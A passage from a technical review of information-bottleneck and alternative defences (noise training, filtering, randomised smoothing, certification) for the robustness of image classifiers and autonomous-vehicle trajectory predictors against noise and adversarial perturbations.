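CEB lowered both errors in every row and in two wider networks. The increase in error caused by the noise fell by about 15% without augmentation and 7% with it. The benefit is modest, and augmentation alone lowered ResNet50's error on noisy images by more than twice as much as CEB alone. Fischer and Alemi trained one network per setting and chose the compression strength that gave the best accuracy on clean test images.

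In networks trained with CEB, augmentation lowered the error on random noise but not under attack. Under a ten-step PGD attack that limited the change to each pixel, CEB lowered ResNet50's error from 99.5% to 91.0%. Adding augmentation raised this error to 97.3%, although it lowered the error on Gaussian noise from 59.6% to 48.0%. Weaker compression in the augmented network may explain part of the rise under attack. For ResNet152 with CEB, augmentation made no difference under the same attack but again greatly lowered the error on noise.

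Fischer and Alemi compared CEB with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. They claimed that many CEB networks did better than an adversarially trained one, even on the kind of attack that network had trained on. The CEB networks also classified about 94–95% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.3% for adversarial training.

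### When the gradient is no guide

A network may appear robust only because the attack failed to find a damaging perturbation. Suppose a predictor rounds every position to the nearest 10 cm and then applies the two-point rule. A tiny change to a position almost always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack fails. Yet if the last position is close to a rounding boundary, moving it by a millimetre can shift the forecast by 1.3 m.

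Gradient obfuscation occurs when harmful inputs exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Flat or jagged loss surfaces can cause it, as can random noise inside the network. The problem is common. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the developers of AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks that needs no tuning, retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

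### The 2021 re-evaluation

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) tested the variational bottleneck and CEB against worst-case perturbations. For each setting, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and compared them with ordinary networks of the same structure.

On handwritten digits, the variational bottleneck again did much better than an ordinary network under the one-step attack. But it kept more than 10% accuracy even when the attack could change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size can turn every image solid grey, which leaves any classifier guessing among ten digits. The attack had therefore missed much more harmful changes. Korshunova and colleagues then used PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 0.2 per pixel, and accuracy fell to zero as they increased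 the number of restarts. With a limit of 0.1, enough restarts could make the bottleneck networks less accurate than ordinary ones.

On CIFAR-10, a 20-step PGD attack with a single restart was unreliable even for undefended networks, some of which scored higher than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained one. Korshunova and colleagues therefore ran three stronger attacks in sequence, with 5 to 10 restarts and 100 to 200 steps each. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The best CEB network kept 15.8%, but the results varied widely between seeds. This network's loss surface was largely flat near the test images they examined, which explains why gradients were little help in finding adversarial examples.

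Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck networks and that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence. They did not settle whether it is any better than no defence. The 15.8% result suggests that it can be, but the variation between seeds could come from poor initialisation, training difficulties, or attacks that still missed harmful inputs. They also trained their own, smaller networks, so they did not directly retest Fischer and Alemi's.

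One of their examples shows that a bottleneck may keep a fragile feature it does not need. A classifier predicts a label of +1 or −1 from two features. The first always has the same sign as the label and ranges from −10 to 10. The second has the same sign as the label only 90% of the time and ranges from −1 to 1. The sign of the first feature is enough to predict the label, so an ideal code needs only one bit. But the trained bottleneck classifier used both features, and changing the second by 1 was an effective attack. In a trajectory predictor, a small but informative movement that noise can easily reverse could be a similarly fragile feature.

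### Checks that can mislead

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* argued that its CIFAR-10 network did not rely on gradient obfuscation, because attacks generated on other networks were even less effective against it than attacks that used its own gradient. If that gradient had been useless, the attacks from other networks should have worked better.

This test belongs to a common checklist of five warning signs:

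- one-step attacks work better than multi-step attacks
- attacks without access to the network's gradient work better than those with it
- attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail
- random search finds harmful inputs
- allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can pass all five checks for gradient obfuscation even when its apparent robustness comes from obfuscation. The paper studied a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. In one comparison, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

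A bottleneck in sampled mode also adds noise inside the network, so an attack on it needs the same averaging. In mean mode, the attack needs no averaging, but flat loss surfaces can still make it less effective.

### Later bottleneck defences

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, argue that earlier bottlenecks are weak against attacks because they add noise to the code. Their version estimates I(X;T) with a separate network, as MINE does, and needs no noise. They report that it resists attacks better than several other bottlenecks. The best results came from values of β near the bend in the bottleneck curve, beyond which extra information about the input adds little about the label.

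Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, found that some robustness remained under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, an undefended network was 0% accurate, the variational bottleneck 18.6% and their version 28.7%. Their version adds noise to the code several times and penalises differences in how the output responds. The variational bottleneck's accuracy is close to the best CEB result of Korshunova and colleagues, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

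Hua and colleagues use four checks similar to those above to rule out obfuscation in their own version. Their results for the plain variational bottleneck include one of the warning signs, since a one-step attack lowered its accuracy further without access to the network's gradient (to 39.4%) than with it (to 41.9%). On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept 61.2% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, far above the 35.9% for their method. On CIFAR-100, the variational bottleneck kept 8.5% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 70.1% for the undefended network.

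More recent work combines the bottleneck with adversarial training. In information bottleneck distillation, a student network learns from an adversarially trained teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. In one version, the student imitates the internal features of both teachers. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 84.0% on clean images and 51.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.3% and 51.8% with one teacher.

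These figures are much higher than for bottlenecks alone, but they are not evidence that compression protects a network. The term used as a proxy for compression is the squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's, which can be small even if both retain a great deal of information about the input. The student is also trained on attacked images throughout. Takahashi and colleagues cite research that identifies adversarial training as the source of robustness, which distillation then passes on to the student.

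### Attacks on trajectory predictors

Attacks make forecasts considerably worse, even though a track contains far fewer numbers than an image and a real car has to be able to drive the altered track. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) moved each observed position by at most 1 m and kept speed and acceleration within the range seen in normal driving. This raised the prediction error by about 150% across ten combinations of predictor and dataset. In 62% of attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane's width.

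In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that predict the path of the car they run in. Each network receives 97 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and the ten nearest road users. The attacks could change each number by 0.05 in its own unit, such as 5 cm for a position or about 3 degrees for a heading. Without an attack, the final error was below 0.08 m. A one-step attack raised it by 1.8 to 2.9 m and a ten-step attack by up to about 8 m, so testing only the one-step attack would have greatly understated the danger. However, the attacks could also alter the entries that indicate whether a road user exists, which ordinary position errors would not do.

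Obfuscating gradients would not be enough to protect a predictor, because some attacks don't need access to them. Zhang and colleagues developed an attack that needs only the predictor's outputs, and *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents another that works without access to the network's internals.

No published work appears to evaluate a trajectory predictor with an information bottleneck under strong attacks. Jost and colleagues tested theirs with random noise and by removing agents, and Li and colleagues tested NATRA with several kinds of random noise. Such tests exist for other defences. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adapts adversarial training to this task, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) examines averaging over noisy copies of the input.

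The designs of the two bottleneck methods give little reason to expect strong protection. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker drives the target agent, the car whose future the model predicts. The conditional bottleneck doesn't compress the target's own track, so it doesn't guard against this attack. NATRA processes that track, but its denoiser is likely to reproduce errors that persist over the whole track, and an attacker can choose such an error, as in the fitted-line example.

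A noise test alone cannot show that a predictor is secure. A convincing attack test would compare the bottleneck with the same network at β = 0, using several attacks with many restarts, including at least one gradient-free attack. It should measure the error of the most confident path as well as minADE. The attacks should also include the attacker's later movements. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, 2025) altered both the observed track and the path driven afterwards, within a car's physical limits, and found weaknesses that attacks on the observed track alone had missed.

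## Training on noise, filtering and smoothing as alternatives

The obvious alternative to a bottleneck is to train the predictor on noisy tracks, which requires no extra network, no estimate of mutual information and no β. Other methods filter or average the inputs without changing the trained predictor. A bottleneck is worth adding only if it achieves something these methods do not.

### Training noise as a gradient penalty

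Suppose that at every training step we add fresh Gaussian noise ε, with variance v, to each input coordinate. Take a single output f(x) with target y and squared error. If the noise is small,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient of f at x and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Now insert this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms with a single ε average to zero, (g·ε)² averages to v‖g‖², and εᵀHε averages to v times the trace of H. To first order in v, the average loss is

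(f(x) − y)² + v‖g‖² + v (f(x) − y) · trace(H).

The last term is awkward because it has no lower limit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that network training can do without it. Averaged over all the futures that can follow x, f(x) − y is the gap between the forecast and the average future. Squared error alone would make this gap zero, and small noise changes the best forecast only by an amount proportional to v. The whole term is then of order v², which leaves

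(f(x) − y)² + v‖g‖².

Training on noise is therefore roughly the same as penalising the squared gradient, with the noise variance as the penalty weight. This is the Fisher information penalty again, with the forecast as the code. Bishop notes that one can also minimise the penalised loss directly, without adding noise.

For a linear rule, H is zero, so the formula is exact for noise of any size. In the pedestrian example, the penalty is the squared forecast error that the noise causes. Training on noise therefore strongly favours the fitted line, whereas an information penalty computed on clean straight tracks does not.

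The two methods also differ in whether they account for scale. The weight v is in square metres, so the penalty depends on how large the noise is compared with the movement it disturbs. The bottleneck in the earlier car example dropped the sideways movement whether it varied by 0.1 m or by 2 m. The table compares the bottleneck with a linear predictor trained on the right noise, using squared error on noisy inputs in m².

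| Training | Sideways movement varies by 0.1 m | By 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Clean tracks, bottleneck with β = 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Noisy tracks | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Training on noise reduces the response to sideways movement by 80% in the first case and 1% in the second. It also gives a lower error on clean inputs than the bottleneck in both cases. But it requires knowing the noise, and the bottleneck achieves most of the benefit in the first case without that knowledge.

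If the noise level varies between tracks, a predictor can train on a range of levels and infer each track's level from the input. In the pedestrian example, the scatter around the fitted line indicates how unreliable a track is. The bottleneck was supposed to discard this scatter, but a code that does so loses that information.

### Retraining vehicle predictors

Salehi and colleagues tested training on noise with DeMo++, the least sensitive of their five vehicle predictors, and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive. For vehicles reported by radio, they drew the position error from between 0.1 and 2 m, and they left the rest of the training unchanged. As an alternative, they kept the original networks and ran a Kalman filter on the target's track.

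With position errors of 2 m, filtering the inputs left prediction error at up to 2.5 times its clean-input level for DeMo++ and 4 times for Forecast-MAE, while retraining kept both networks within about 1.2 times. Retraining also helped with position errors larger than any used in training. At 5 m, the retrained networks' minFDE over six paths was about 1.5 m for DeMo++ and 1.8 m for Forecast-MAE, compared with 3.0 m and 9.8 m with the filter.

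The comparison puts the filter at a disadvantage because its settings assumed measurement errors of 0.3 m at every noise level. At 5 m, it therefore gave the measured positions far too much weight. Salehi and colleagues also did not retrain a network on filtered tracks. Still, the gap at 2 m and above is large enough that retraining on noisy tracks looks like the better default.

The good results at 5 m probably depend on the kind of noise. A line fitted through 50 positions with 5 m of independent noise would be off by about 4 m in each coordinate after six seconds. However, the predictors also receive speed and heading, and the radio error, as described, affects only positions. If speed and heading are accurate, the network needs the positions only to locate the vehicle, and averaging 50 of them leaves an error of 0.7 m. The car's own sensors could also see many targets for part of the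 time. Retraining can make a network rely more on speed than on position, but training a bottleneck on clean tracks does not encourage this.

### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no retraining. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the predictor on all of them and averages the results:

g(x) = average of f(x + ε).

If f is linear, the noise cancels and g is the same as f. Smoothing therefore does nothing for the two-point rule, which is linear, whereas training on noise can change the rule. Smoothing helps when the forecast jumps or bends sharply as the input changes. In the earlier predictor that rounds positions to the nearest 10 cm, a one-millimetre error can move the forecast by 1.3 m, and smoothing with noise of 0.1 m reduces this to 1.3 cm.

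In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of adding the noise. One adds it directly to the positions, which makes the copies jagged. The other adds it to the control inputs, such as acceleration, and recomputes the track, so each copy is a path a car could drive. They attacked two predictors, ADAPT and Trajectron++, on left turns from a driving simulator (L-GAP) and on German roundabouts (rounD). The table gives the average displacement error in metres, with smoothing noise equivalent to 0.25 m and 20 copies per forecast.

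| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, L-GAP | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT, rounD | none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | none | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
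| | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |

For ADAPT on L-GAP, smoothing the controls halved the error under the strongest attack without increasing the error on clean data. For Trajectron++ on the same dataset, smoothing was hardly worth doing. On rounD, the attack severely degraded the predictions of plain Trajectron++, and smoothing helped a great deal, but it raised the clean error from 0.116 m to at least 0.300 m in every version tested. The abstract's statement that smoothing works "without compromising accuracy" does not hold here.

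The right kind of noise also depends on the predictor. Smoothing the positions nearly tripled ADAPT's clean error on rounD, to 1.50 m. Smoothing the controls of Trajectron++ without retraining it, using noise equivalent to 1 m, doubled its error under the weakest attack, to 10.6 m.

Some of the robustness may be only apparent. With smoothed controls, ADAPT's error on L-GAP fell from 1.56 m under an attack of up to 0.5 m to 1.43 m under an attack of up to 1 m. A stronger attack that does less harm is one of the warning signs of gradient obfuscation listed earlier. Schumann and colleagues also do not say whether their attack averaged its gradient over the smoothing noise.

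### What a certificate guarantees

Unlike a bottleneck or training on noise, smoothing makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can move the forecast beyond a certain limit.

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) take the median of the noisy forecasts instead of the mean, separately for each coordinate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the smoothing noise, R the total length of the perturbation, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard Gaussian is below z. The perturbed median lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. If R is 0.1 m and σ is 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, because the perturbation shifts the noisy copies by half a standard deviation, which can raise a probability of 50% to at most 69%.

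For a linear rule with weight vector w, these bounds lie R‖w‖ on either side of the forecast, whatever the value of σ. With R = 0.1 m, that is 1.8 m for the two-point rule and 0.24 m for the fitted line. The certificate correctly measures each rule's fragility but doesn't reduce it.

Bahari and colleagues certified three pedestrian predictors for R = 0.1 m. Smoothing raised EqMotion's final error only from 1.12 to 1.14 m, and the guaranteed worst case was 2.07 m. Adding a Wiener filter, a classical noise filter, before the predictor narrowed the bounds by about a third at the same accuracy. A forecast using 100 noisy copies of the input took less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics card.

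The guarantee covers only small perturbations. R is the length of the whole perturbation over nine positions, which allows only about 3 cm at each. Independent noise of 0.2 m in every coordinate has a typical length of 0.85 m, far outside the certificate. The bounds also apply only to the forecast, so the pedestrian's actual path may lie outside them. They are also wide enough to make planning difficult. For smoothed EqMotion, at least one neighbour was inside the bounds in 57% of cases, although its forecasts collided with a neighbour in only 10.6%.

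Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify whether the error stays below a safety threshold s. They count how many noisy copies give a safe forecast and calculate a lower confidence limit p for the true share. If p exceeds one half, the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 10,000 copies, all of them safe, and their confidence level of 99.9%, p is 0.9993 and R is 3.2σ. For any perturbation shorter than R, at least half of the noisy copies would still give a safe forecast. That is not a guarantee for the particular path the predictor returns.

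In most of the *TrajRS* tests, a forecast counts as safe if the best of 20 paths has an average error below 2 m. This limit is lenient for pedestrians. Someone walking at 1 m/s is on average 2.6 m from their starting point over the 12 predicted steps, so a forecast that they will stand still would exceed the limit by only 0.6 m. *TrajRS* also has a stricter version that requires at least 99% of the possible paths to be safe, again with 99.9% confidence. On the scene tested, this version could not certify AgentFormer or MemoNet at 2 m, but it certified Trajectron++ and MID for perturbations of up to 0.73 m.

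Both the safety threshold and the choice of the best path require the true future, so these certificates are for testing a predictor before use. Smoothing's effect on clean error is also hard to judge. AgentFormer's minADE fell from 0.28 to 0.14 m with light smoothing and rose to 0.41 m with heavy smoothing, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to as much as 0.59 m. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvements to a step, absent from the base models, that clusters the paths from all noisy copies into 20 representatives.

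### Errors that persist, and inputs that go missing

Nearly all the noise so far has been independent from one position to the next, but a real tracker's errors persist. Suppose the pedestrian's positions still have errors of 0.2 m, but neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.85. The forecast error of the two-point rule falls from 3.5 to 1.4 m in each coordinate, because the last two errors are now similar and largely cancel in the measured step. The error of the fitted line rises from 0.48 to 0.57 m, because persistent errors look like real movement and averaging removes less of them. A network trained on independent noise therefore learns to weight the positions in a way that doesn't suit a real tracker's errors.

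In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) simulated three faults other than noise that they had met when running predictors in a real vehicle: a missing road map, a road user detected so late that only one position is available, and a badly wrong heading. They then retrained each network on the original data plus a copy with the fault. The table gives minADE in metres on the Waymo data. Before retraining, the error on clean data was 1.39 m for MotionCNN and 1.34 m for MultiPath++.

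| Predictor and fault | With fault | With fault, retrained | Clean, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN, no map | 2.93 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| MotionCNN, late detection | 3.96 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| MotionCNN, wrong heading | 18.74 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| MultiPath++, no map | 2.30 | 1.81 | 1.56 |
| MultiPath++, late detection | 2.49 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| MultiPath++, wrong heading | 20.70 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Retraining helped in every row, though barely for MultiPath++ with late detections. The error on clean inputs fell in four rows and rose in two, by at most 16%. The large recovery from the wrong heading depended on the heading always being off by exactly 90 degrees, since a network can learn to recognise and undo a fixed rotation but not a random one.

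Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that this kind of training protects only against faults that someone has anticipated. This limitation is the best argument for a general defence such as a bottleneck. But when a map or track is missing, the predictor lacks information, and it is not clear how penalising it for retaining information would compensate.

Trackers also swap identities, so that one person's track continues with another person's positions. *RealTraj* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2024) avoids this problem by using detections instead of tracks. Its network receives all the positions detected in past frames, without identities. It first trains on simulated crowds, where it has to forecast, fill in missing detections, correct noisy ones and work out which belong to the same person.

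On a version of ETH/UCY with many missing positions, *RealTraj* had an average minADE of 0.30 m. The next best method, EqMotion with a separate network to fill in the missing positions, had 0.45 m. About three quarters of that difference came from one of the five scenes. On the complete ETH/UCY data, *RealTraj* was slightly less accurate than EqMotion (0.23 m against 0.21 m).

The ablation by Fujii and colleagues supports what NATRA's ablation suggested about masking. With noisy positions as input, the full method had an average error of 0.43 m. The error rose to 0.45 m without the denoising task and to 0.51 m without the task of filling in missing detections, so training to fill in missing detections reduced the error more than training to remove noise.

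### Giving the predictor each position's uncertainty

A filter produces a cleaner track but usually discards information about which positions were doubtful. Suppose seven of the pedestrian's positions have errors of 0.1 m and the last one, measured as someone else walks past, has an error of 1 m. The line fitted to all eight gives a forecast error of 1.4 m in each coordinate. Ignoring the last position reduces the error to 0.3 m, but a predictor can do this only if it has some sign that the position is unreliable.

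The simplest such sign is a yes-or-no flag. The task in *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025), where a robot observes pedestrians with its own camera, includes a flag for every position that marks whether it is valid. Da Silva Martins and colleagues instead give the predictor a full covariance for each position. At every step, a tracker has several detections that might belong to the person. Detection k has position mₖ, covariance Cₖ and a weight wₖ that reflects how well it fits the track. With m as the weighted average position, the covariance is

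V = Σₖ wₖ Cₖ + Σₖ wₖ (mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ.

The first sum is the uncertainty of the detections, and the second is the uncertainty about which one is correct. Two equally plausible detections 1 m apart contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the line between them. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they contribute 0.3 m. The covariance of a single detection is computed from the size of its box and the detector's confidence, which the paper describes as a rough cue and not a calibrated estimate.

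The network's first layer then takes five numbers per position instead of two, and the output is a Gaussian around each predicted position. For training, Da Silva Martins and colleagues add simulated errors that drift over time, with sizes taken from a real tracker. In the full method, the network also learns to match the forecasts of a teacher network that receives the clean tracks.

The next table gives minADE over 20 paths, in metres, on real tracker output from one street camera. The last fifth of the video was the test set.

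| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Independent Gaussian errors | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Persistent errors | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Persistent errors and teacher | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| NATRA reimplementation | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Making the simulated errors persistent helped VISTA a lot and MART very little. Surprisingly, training on simulated errors worked better than training on the tracker's real output. The paper suggests that training on real output fits a network too closely to one tracker's errors. Another possible reason is that the tracker also produced the futures in those training tracks, since NATRA lost its advantage when its training futures were noisy.

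The uncertainty inputs account for a modest part of the gain. For VISTA trained on persistent errors, adding them lowered minADE from 0.72 to 0.67 m, and Gaussian outputs then lowered it to 0.64 m. Da Silva Martins and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show how the network uses changes in uncertainty along a track. A test with the same covariance at every position would help to answer this question.

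### Comparisons with a bottleneck

The table summarises the defences. "Clean error" is the change compared with the same predictor without the defence.

| Defence | Required knowledge of the noise | Cost per forecast | Clean error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bottleneck on surrounding agents | None, but choosing β well takes noisy validation tracks | Very small | 2% lower to 4% higher | One study; noise test on two predictors |
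| Bottleneck denoiser (NATRA) | Noisy training tracks of the right kind | About 14% more time | Unchanged if trained on clean tracks | One study and one reimplementation |
| Training on noise | Type and rough size | None | 4% lower to 16% higher | Several studies, one with real trackers |
| Filters | Rough size and a model of the motion | Very small | Slightly higher | Several studies; usually behind training on noise |
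| Randomised smoothing | A limit on its size | 20 to 10,000 forecasts | Slightly lower to more than doubled | Three studies, mostly of attacks |
| Uncertainty as input | An estimate for every position | Small | Not reported | One study with real trackers |
| Detections without identities | Simulated gaps and position errors | No tracker needed | Similar to other predictors | One study, mostly simulated faults |

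Only NATRA has been compared directly with these alternatives, and the results depend on the noise. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, it clearly outperformed networks that were also trained on noisy tracks but had no filter. The test noise was independent and matched the training noise exactly.

On the street-camera tracks, the NATRA reimplementation beat training on independent noise for two of the three predictors. It was behind training on persistent errors in minADE, but the two were closer in minFDE, where NATRA was 0.03 m lower for MART and SingularTrajectory and 0.03 m higher for VISTA. Adding the teacher to training on persistent errors put the competing method ahead of NATRA on both measures for every predictor. The reimplementation's unknown training noise weakens this comparison.

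Neither comparison isolates the effect of the compression term. No published test compares the conditional bottleneck with training on noise, filtering or smoothing on the same predictor. The most useful missing experiment would be to train LAformer with and without the bottleneck, each version once on clean tracks and once on noisy ones.
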